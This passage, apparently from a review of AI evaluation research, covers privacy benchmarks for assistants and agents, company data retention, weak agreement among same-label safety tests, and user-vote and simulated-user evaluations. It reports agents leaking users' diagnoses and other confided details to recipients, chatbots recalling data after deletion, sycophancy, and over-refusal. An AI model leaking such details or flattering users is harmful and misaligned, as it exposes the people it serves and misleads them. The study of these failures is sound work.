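| "I'm seeing my neurologist on Tuesday and will be out from 1 pm." | Yes | Depends on the scoring rule |
| A refusal to write about health matters | No | No |

The refusal would get a perfect score on a test that counted only leaks. The neurologist email is harder to score because benchmarks define a leak differently. PrivacyLens, from 2024, counts a leak if a reader could infer the protected information, while CIMemories, from 2025, counts one only if the message states the whole detail.

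The correct email also depends on the request. If the woman asks the HR department to change her shifts because of her seizures, she may need to disclose the diagnosis. So someone has to decide which disclosures are appropriate. PrivacyLens kept only the cases that at least two of three human annotators considered sensitive. CIMemories had GPT-5 judge each detail while playing three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned, and scored only the details on which all three agreed. This makes the labels easier to defend, but it leaves out the disputed cases in which users might most want good judgement.

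### Knowing the rule and following it

A model can rate information as sensitive and still reveal it. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, introduced ConfAIde, a test with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model rates how sensitive people would consider various kinds of information. At the hardest, it summarizes a meeting or lists action items. In the meeting, colleagues discuss a secret about someone who joins later, along with something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The model should pass on only the deadline. GPT-4's sensitivity ratings closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.8, but at the hardest level it revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT did so 57% of the time, despite instructions to preserve privacy. These percentages are rough because that level has only 20 meeting transcripts.

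In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same 493 cases both as questions and as tasks. In one case, a man asks an assistant to email his manager, and his calendar shows lunch with a recruiter. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing such information was acceptable. When it had to write the message, it leaked information in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

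Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, found a similar gap with agents, systems that let a model take actions such as posting a comment or sending an email. Their 246 tasks on copies of real websites test data minimisation, the principle of using personal information only when a task needs it. In one, an agent approved a colleague's code change and needlessly mentioned someone else's upcoming absence. Most agents leaked information in 12% to 46% of tasks with their default settings. Asking a model about privacy is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it writes.

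### How leaks add up

An assistant with a long memory has many chances to disclose the same fact. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) created ten fictional people, each with about 147 personal details and roughly 46 tasks. They put all of a person's details in the prompt and had models write messages to landlords, employers, doctors and others. One message to an HR benefits coordinator included the user's divorce case number. Another, to a landlord, mentioned the suspension of the user's nursing licence, and a third, to a financial aid office, mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medicine.

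The benchmark counts a detail as leaked if it appears even once in a message where it doesn't belong. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of a person's details after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. For someone with 147 details that should sometimes stay private, 9.6% is about 14 details and 25.1% is about 37.

If every detail had a 9.6% chance of leaking in each run and the runs were independent, five runs would expose about 40% of the details (1 − 0.904⁵). The actual figure was 25.1%, which suggests that some details leak repeatedly while others are fairly safe. Even so, one run exposed fewer than half of the details that leaked over five. Few people ask for the same email five times, so 9.6% is closer to what a user of that model might experience. The 25.1% figure mainly shows how unstable the model's behaviour was.

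More cautious instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also leave out more of the information recipients needed. GPT-4o had the lowest leak rate of the eight models in the main comparison, at 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary details.

CIMemories also has practical problems. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of its memories make sense only alongside others, and that the public version lacks many of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The benchmark has still helped researchers compare ways of training models. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of details after 48 tasks, while a version trained for privacy leaked less than 5%. Training can also make leaks more likely. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful may include remembered details, such as an inheritance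 dispute, in a visa application.

### Current agents

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 936 tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other apps. The table shows how often at least one protected detail reached someone who shouldn't have received it.

| Model | Agent software | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
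|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something and worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. The comparison between rows is more informative. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so the software around a model affects privacy too.

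The agents were much better at protecting information that looks secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also broke rules on medical information less often than broad rules on personal data. So the woman's diagnosis might be safer than her travel plans, although she may not want her manager to see either.

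Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, show that an agent can complete a task and still leak private information. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of their 117 scenarios and leaked something in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included the required information in 81.2% and leaked something in only 13.7%. The researchers searched for scenarios that caused leaks, and they advise using the rates to compare agents, not to estimate how often leaks happen in ordinary use. Three simple safeguards cut the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points among agents that attempted the task, and those agents also included more of the required information. The trade-off between privacy and usefulness in CIMemories is therefore not inevitable.

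### Facts the user never stated

A chatbot can also reveal something that no single conversation contained. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the chatbot may mention the counselling.

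The researchers built 288 such cases and tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Depending on the memory system, the model stated the complete private fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, although it was instructed not to volunteer private information. With the full conversation history, it did so in 22.9%. The model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, so the results are weak evidence about leading chatbots. But they show why checking each stored note for sensitive words isn't enough. The test also wouldn't detect a system that worked out the fact and used it without mentioning it, for example to choose an advertisement.

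### What stays in memory

A chatbot's memory depends partly on how the model behaves and partly on the company, which decides what to store, show the user and delete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) examined memory in five actual products in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 kinds of personal information each, and mentioned the details in ordinary chats without asking the chatbots to remember them. They used unusual details that a chatbot was unlikely to guess later.

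ChatGPT stored 80.7% of the details and Claude 31.3%. Users can't rely on a product's memory page to show everything it has stored. On average across the products, direct questions brought out details from 21% more of the 83 categories than the memory pages listed. The memory pages for Gemini and Copilot listed none of the details, but both products could recall some when asked.

The researchers then deleted the memories and chat histories and repeated their questions. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its replies to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika (a companion chatbot) in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none, though Gemini revealed some details when asked indirectly. One detail ChatGPT still gave was a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, which would be hard to guess. These replies went to the account holder, so no outsider learned anything, but they are evidence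 that information remained available after the user had tried to remove it. An outside audit can't show whether a company kept the information deliberately, deleted it incorrectly or was slow to finish deleting it.

One experiment comes close to the example of the email to the manager. Gemini, the only product that sent emails on its own in these tests, disclosed stored details to an outside recipient in 31.9% of attempts. The details included heavy drinking and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. The researchers used content designed to cause such a leak, to show that one was possible, so 31.9% isn't the rate for ordinary emails.

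### What companies do with conversations

Testing a model with prompts cannot show who reads a chat or how long a company keeps it. In a Stanford study, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues looked for answers in 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They mostly examined the policies in force in May 2025.

All six companies appeared to use consumers' chats for training by default. The evidence for Amazon is a notice in the chatbot's interface, because its written policies didn't cover this. Anthropic had previously used chats only with the user's permission, but announced in August 2025 that it would use them unless the user opted out. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI offered a clear way to opt out, while Meta's documents didn't describe one. The companies typically excluded business customers' chats from training, so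 an employee may have more privacy using the same company's chatbot at work than at home.

Storage periods varied too. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Google's default was 18 months, but it kept chats for three years, separately from the user's account, if human reviewers had read them. It warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Separating a chat from an account doesn't necessarily make it anonymous. Reporters cited by King and colleagues spoke to contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta, and the reporters identified at least one user from the material.

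The study is good evidence of what the companies told users they might do, but not of everything they did. Policies often say that a company "may" use data in some way, and important details can be spread over several pages. Settings show which uses a person can refuse. Breach reports can reveal failures that a policy wouldn't mention, and a court can order a company to keep chats it would otherwise delete. Regulators can also investigate and impose penalties. When King and colleagues wrote, the US Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it, but it had taken no such action against a large chatbot developer. A lack of enforcement doesn't prove that a company handles data well.

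### Shared chats and the changes since

In 2025, chats that people had shared from ChatGPT appeared in search results because OpenAI had let search engines index them. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared chats from its Nova chatbot available for indexing, without the user's name. Leaving out the name does little to protect the user if the chat mentions their employer, town and illness.

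By the standard of contextual integrity, this was a clear failure for anyone who meant to show a conversation to only one friend. But the model itself disclosed nothing, so its score on ConfAIde or CIMemories would have been the same before and after OpenAI removed the feature.

Since then, chatbots have begun to keep more information for longer. In the Stanford study, four of the six companies offered personalization that carried over between chats, and Anthropic's documents didn't specify whether Claude did. Jarin and colleagues report that by mid-2026 Claude and Grok also had long-term memory, and that nearly all the products they list had it on by default. Policies from May 2025 are therefore an unreliable guide to what a user agrees to now. A California law on training data, due to take effect in 2026, may not help much because it requires only high-level summaries.

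### Good scores and public worry

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in simulated conversations and named privacy as a common strength. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of US adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Both findings can be right because the first is about how models behave in conversation and the second is about AI's effect on data security.

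ImpactBench scores how a model behaves towards the person it is talking to. It treats AI as affecting privacy indirectly, through what a model "recommends or discourages". A model can do well by giving sensible advice about passwords or suspicious messages, and it has few opportunities to pass personal details to anyone else when it is talking to only one person. A good score is therefore compatible with the high leak rates of agents that send emails.

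The survey, by contrast, asked about AI as a whole, and about six in ten adults also lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A good score in simulated conversations doesn't resolve their concern, although their expectations don't prove that personal information has become less secure. For example, a chatbot could write the woman with epilepsy a discreet email to her manager while its developer keeps her diagnosis for five years and trains its next model on it.

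## Do tests with the same name measure the same thing?

Privacy tests cover very different behaviour, from reciting training text to mentioning a diagnosis in an email, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. The same may be true of tests for any other concern with a one-word name. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests with the same name rank models in the same order. They found that safety tests with the same label often agree only weakly.

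### How to compare two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores and considers only the order of the models. Suppose five models take two privacy tests and a mathematics test:

| Model | Rank on privacy test 1 | Rank on privacy test 2 | Rank on mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 4 |

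If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A result of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. For privacy test 1 and the mathematics test, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For the two privacy tests, they add up to 26, so ρ = −0.3. Privacy test 1 correlates much better with the mathematics test than with the other privacy test, which is a good reason to check its questions.

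Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, since two random orderings of five models would have a correlation of 0.8 or higher about 7% of the time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with two safety tests for agents. One measured how often a model recognised harmless actions as harmless, and the other measured how little of a harmful task it carried out. The correlation between them was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18 models.

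### What the 53 models showed

Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark by how its makers described it. They used four labels for the 17 capability benchmarks: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. They used seven for the 39 safety benchmarks: refusal (declining harmful requests), over-refusal (declining harmless ones), safety detection (recognising unsafe text), ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

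The researchers dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four barely separated the best models from the middling ones, and the other four seemed to reward following the answer format. For example, bAbI's instructions required a one-word answer, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". On those 52 questions, 47 models scored zero.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers compared the average correlation between tests that shared a label with the average between tests that didn't.

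| Comparison | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between capability tests with the same label, minus agreement between safety tests with the same label | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Agreement between capability tests with the same label, minus agreement between those with different labels (without summarization) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Correlation between refusal and over-refusal tests | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

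For refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between tests of the same kind were often close to zero or negative. A model's rank on one bias test is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another. Among capability tests, however, a reasoning test correlated with a knowledge test about as well as with another reasoning test, so the two labels may describe much the same general ability.

The researchers also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of tests, they compared assuming that one underlying trait explained a model's answers to both with assuming a separate trait for each test. Among tests with the same label, assuming separate traits raised the predictions' AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability tests and 0.032 for safety tests. Both gains are small, but they are consistent with the rankings.

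### Most of the users' worries are missing

The study's seven safety labels don't include hallucination or manipulation. The study counts TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, as a knowledge test. It has only one sycophancy test, a multiple-choice test labelled as unsafe behaviour, so it can't show whether sycophancy tests agree with each other, although SycEval and ELEPHANT evidently don't.

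The privacy label covers two tests. For ConfAIde, the researchers scored how closely a model's sensitivity ratings matched people's, and left out the harder task of summarizing a meeting without revealing a secret. PersonalInfoLeak checks whether a model gives out a person's email address. Neither measures whether an assistant passes on something its user confided.

The researchers also left out multi-turn tests and tests that need human graders, and allowed replies of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Their results therefore apply to short exchanges. The study would have missed most of the flattery that FIGS found, and most of the errors that accumulate in long answers, even if it had included tests for them.

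### When a safety score follows general ability

Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other safety tests. The average difference in correlation was only 0.04, so this result is much less striking than the weak agreement among safety tests.

Safety scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with capability, so more capable models tended to score worse. The tests' design probably explains much of this. A model that has memorised more of its training text can give out more email addresses. One of the three unsafe-behaviour tests, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks, and a correct answer counts against the model. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. A good safety score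 on WMDP can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it declines to share it.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined tracked general capability closely. It combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into one score and correlated that with the model's safety scores. In this table, a higher safety score always means better behaviour.

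| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both test machine ethics, but more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. Knowing what is right and acting on it are different abilities, as the privacy tests also showed. The models tested were old, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, so the sycophancy result doesn't show that today's most capable chatbots flatter more.

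Ren and colleagues worry that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. This matters less to users, because if a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, its answers are better whatever caused the improvement. But a TruthfulQA score then adds little to what a general knowledge test already shows, and it doesn't measure whether a model will abandon a correct answer to please someone.

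### How a bias question can measure reasoning

*BBQ* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice examples about stereotypes. Each question comes with a passage that leaves out the information needed to answer it and a fuller version that supplies it. In an example of the first kind from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct.

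A model may choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it fails to detect that the passage doesn't contain the answer. If the passage included the fact that Maria lifts heavier weights, the question would mostly test reading.

BBQ can separate the two explanations. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains that BBQ gives both an accuracy score and a bias score for each kind of question, and that a bias score near zero means little or no lean towards stereotypes. Suppose two models answer 100 questions that the passage doesn't answer. The first correctly answers "unknown" 70 times, chooses the stereotyped person 15 times and chooses the other person 15 times. The second correctly answers "unknown" 80 times and chooses the stereotyped person 20 times. The second model is more accurate, but all its errors follow the stereotype, while the first model's errors show no lean.

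Companies more often report accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its correlation with reasoning tests was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They expected this because *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) had identified three broad abilities, comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and found that BBQ accuracy was associated mainly with reasoning.

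Averaging the ambiguous questions with the full-information ones makes BBQ's accuracy score even harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the full-information questions correlated with general capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous questions correlated at −0.37. BBQ includes the full-information questions as a comparison, but some developers have reported scores on them as evidence of safety.

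Some tests pass this kind of check. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

### The effect of the scoring format

Two tests may also agree because they have the same format. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how well pairs of tests would agree, using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests. A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or an LLM judge) predicted agreement better than a shared label did, with a coefficient of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between tests with and without an LLM judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058, so a shared label no longer predicted better agreement.

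These coefficients are less conclusive than they appear, because format and label overlap heavily in this sample. An LLM judge scored every refusal test but one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests, so few cases can separate the effect of the judge from the effect of testing refusal. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, does support the researchers' interpretation, because its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests.

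The bias tests provide better evidence. If they measured bias against particular groups, scores on BBQ's gender questions should agree more with scores on another benchmark's gender questions than with scores on BBQ's race questions. Instead, scores for different groups on the same benchmark agreed far better than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. Some models may be equally biased about gender and race, but that wouldn't explain why two tests of gender bias disagree.

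### What the makers of tests leave undefined

Tests with the same name may disagree because their makers understood the name differently. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of the 445 therefore had a widely accepted definition.

The choice of questions can make tests with the same name differ more. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% took their questions only from data that were easy to obtain, a practice known as convenience sampling, and another 27.0% did so in part. Two bias tests built this way may cover different stereotypes. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether two benchmarks really disagree or whether the models were too close to rank. About a third included a comparison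 with other benchmarks on a similar subject. The review covers leading research conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies published on their own.

Safety tests have similar problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They also found that 81% tested only for risks chosen in advance, 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and 68% used single-turn exchanges.

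A pass rate doesn't reflect how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%). But hate or toxicity made up 0.14% of real requests in a public collection, and self-harm only 0.05%. The estimated rates of harmful answers are about 7 per 100,000 requests for hate or toxicity and 1 per 100,000 for self-harm.

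### Bad tests, or a construct with several parts?

Weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, including pulse and breathing, that don't have to correlate with each other. Privacy could also have parts that don't correlate. Tests may also disagree because people's values differ. One developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) noted that stereotypes vary around the world, and wanted benchmarks to include more perspectives instead of forcing raters to agree.

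Refusal and over-refusal tests both concern how cautious a model is, but they measure distinct parts of caution. A model that declined every request would score perfectly on refusal tests and fail every over-refusal test. Using a separate trait for each test in a pair, instead of one shared trait, improved predictions of individual answers only a little for two refusal tests (0.021) or two over-refusal tests (0.010), but much more for one of each (0.062).

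Researchers could look for the same pattern in privacy tests. They would first have to define the parts of privacy, such as judging what is sensitive, keeping a detail out of an email and not reciting training text, and then find or build at least two tests of each part in different formats. If the parts are real, tests of the same part should agree whatever their format. If tests agree only when they share a format, the format probably explains the agreement.

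They would also have to run each test more than once, because random variation weakens agreement. If two tests each produce rankings that correlate at only 0.6 from one run to the next, we would expect the tests to correlate with each other at about 0.6 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

Differences in general ability can make two tests look more or less alike than they are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that abilities inferred from benchmark scores often reflect model size, so two tests may agree only because larger models do better on both. Desai and colleagues didn't adjust their main comparisons for this. A weak model can also look safe because it can't carry out harmful tasks. In Wang and colleagues' agent tests, Llama 3.1 8B completed less of the harmful tasks than any of the other 17 models, but it was the worst at recognising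 harmless actions. The score counted what a model completed, not whether it refused, so Llama may have been unable to finish the harmful tasks.

The most useful check is whether a test predicts results other than its own. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the harmful-task scores and scores on a separate test of prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result doesn't validate either as a test of safety in general. Researchers could check a privacy test against how often an assistant in everyday use sends a personal detail to the wrong recipient. If a test of sensitivity ratings didn't predict these errors, it might still measure what a model knows about privacy, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to connect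 a chatbot to their email.

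## Do tests built around real or simulated users come closer?

A flattery or privacy score would be more useful if it predicted how an AI behaves in everyday use. Testers have tried to approximate everyday use by collecting people's votes, reusing their past requests, simulating users, and measuring what happens in a company's own traffic. Each method captures only part of it.

| Method | What it keeps from ordinary use | What it loses |
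|---|---|---|
| Public votes between answers | People's own questions and their reactions | Errors and flattery that voters don't notice |
| Tasks taken from logged conversations | Real requests in people's own words | The user's reaction to the new reply |
| Simulated users | A conversation that responds to the model | What real people know, want and put up with |
| Measurement on real traffic | Real requests in their usual proportions | Most ways for outsiders to check the result |

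### Public votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is the best-known voting site. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Software then turns the votes into a ranking. In the simplest version, each model has a strength *s*, and the chance that model A beats model B is

*P* = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

A model with a strength of 3 should therefore win 75% of its votes against a model with a strength of 1. The software estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly.

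Voting is a good way to find out which answers people like, because voters ask their own questions and no tester has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. But someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness may not know which of two confident answers is wrong. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) cite research in which people cared more about whether an answer agreed with them than about its errors, and a study in which raters gave too little weight to factual mistakes and favoured assertive answers. People also rate flattering advice more highly, so a chatbot could rise in the ranking by flattering voters. Statisticians can adjust for features that a program can count, such as length or headings, but flattery is much harder to measure.

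The voters are anonymous volunteers, so nobody knows how closely they resemble ordinary users either. Petrova and colleagues add that many vote after very little conversation, and that companies can distort the ranking by testing models privately before release.

The researchers work for Prolific, the paid-survey company, and control who votes in their own ranking, HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three exchanges. They picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities.

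Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models, although it ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks. Rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a French model, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

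Such differences can decide the result on a site whose operators don't know who its voters are. Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer model A to model B. If 80% of the voters are younger, A wins with 56%. If only 30% are, A gets 46% and loses. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups of LMArena voters also differ substantially in which of two models they prefer.

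HUMAINE reveals less about users' worries. People declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or the conversations, which typically lasted six exchanges, may have given them little opportunity to misbehave. In TechRadar's *AI's biggest blind spot isn't politics, it's your health*, a Prolific researcher favours the second explanation, arguing that situations that really test a model's ethics rarely come up in ordinary chats. If so, recruiting more voters wouldn't help much, and testers would have to create those situations themselves.

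### Requests from real logs

Testers can also collect past requests and have new models answer them. WildBench, from 2024, takes challenging requests from WildChat, the public collection of conversations, and gives an LLM judge a checklist for each one. The requests keep the vague wording and odd mixtures of demands that a test writer might tidy up. But WildBench favours challenging requests, so a low score doesn't show how often a model fails on everyday ones. The paper also compares WildBench's rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Agreement between the two is evidence that the judge and the voters rate similar models highly, but not that either detects false claims.

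The user's messages in a log also can't change in response to a new model. If someone's third message objects to a mistake by the old model, it may make no sense after the new model's reply. Testers can avoid this by keeping the conversation up to a certain point and having the new model write only the next reply, but then they can't see how the person would have responded.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested how well WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, can substitute for the company's private logs. Researchers had models continue 100,000 WildChat conversations, estimated how often various unwanted behaviours would occur, and compared the estimates with the rates in ChatGPT. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent ChatGPT conversations. An error of 2.44 would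 turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into an estimate of about 24 or 4. That is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but not to choose between two chatbots with similar rates.

### ImpactBench and its simulated users

ImpactBench, where models did well on privacy, uses simulated users instead of logged conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built it from 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric measures whether one behaviour appears in a conversation. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, 460 metrics describe desirable behaviours, such as recommending professional help, and 349 describe undesirable ones.

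For each of 809 metrics, a language model writes three situations, each with a teenager in one version and an adult in the other. Testing ten models therefore produces 48,540 conversations. The simulated user has a hidden aim that puts pressure on the model. It raises certain points at set moments, improvises in between and makes typing mistakes. An LLM judge then reads each conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

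The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points in avoiding undesirable behaviour but by only 15.9 in showing desirable behaviour, so a user choosing between these models would learn more from the results on undesirable behaviour.

Some failures appeared only as the conversation went on. One model gave a balanced account of a job offer, then told the user to turn it down when pressed for a definite answer. Another began by asking for a student's ideas but ended up writing the whole essay. On physical health, models passed 72.9% of the metrics for desirable behaviour but only 34.9% of those for undesirable behaviour, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medicines without involving a clinician.

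In emotional conversations, models encouraged the user to keep talking all but 1.7% of the time. This measure addresses the worry about companion chatbots more directly than most manipulation tests do. But a measure like this could also count a polite offer to talk more, so the figure doesn't show that nearly every reply was manipulative.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, as MIT Media Lab warns. Experts rated 81.4% of a sample of the conversations as realistic, but they also found significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9%, and a realistic conversation can still be much harder than most of the ones people have.

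The evidence for the judge is fairly good but narrow. An outside panel gave 297 ratings covering 18 of the 809 metrics, and the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is much better than chance (kappa 0.667). The experts agreed with each other far less on some metrics than on others, and they considered the examples adequate in only 60.6% of assessments. For the more disputed behaviours, a better judge wouldn't be enough, because experts would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

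### A label for people who don't read benchmarks

ImpactBench also presents its results in an "AI Nutrition Label", a one-page summary of a single model. The label grades how well the model avoids each kind of harm, such as sycophancy or factual hallucination, and how well it promotes each benefit, such as learning. Readers can compare two models side by side and trace any grade back to the metrics and conversations behind it. This is an advantage over a single index number, because a parent who doubts a grade can read what the chatbot wrote to a simulated teenager.

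The comparison with food could mislead, though. Unlike a food label, which lists the amount of sugar in a portion, a sycophancy grade doesn't show how much flattery a person will encounter in a week. The tests also leave out the system prompts, memory and safeguards of the products people use.

A reader who combines the grades also has to decide how much each one matters. Suppose model X passes 80% of the metrics for desirable behaviour and 50% of those for undesirable behaviour, while model Y passes 70% and 58%. With equal weights, X leads by 65 to 64. If the metrics for undesirable behaviour count twice as much, Y leads by 62 to 60. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues varied the weights of the benchmarks, broad groups of models stayed together but some adjacent models swapped places, so a one-place difference in the ranking is a poor reason to choose a chatbot. For the same reason, MIT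 Media Lab declines to name a best model, although the platform displays an aggregate ranking.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

In the medical experiment, simulated patients made better decisions than real people and varied far too little. Newer studies have compared simulated users with real ones in other kinds of conversation.

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly disagreed or agreed with a view the user had stated. Huang had several language models write the user's next message and compared their versions with what the user actually wrote. An LLM judge decided whether each message pushed back, for example by disputing what the chatbot had written.

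| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after the chatbot disagreed | Pushed back after it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real people objected more when the chatbot disagreed with them, while GPT-6 Luna objected equally often whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed. Luna's behaviour depended more on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a view that another language model judged to be mistaken, Luna pushed back 58% of the time and real users 12%. In one conversation, a person argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The person repeated the argument, whereas Luna, playing the same person, explained why it was wrong.

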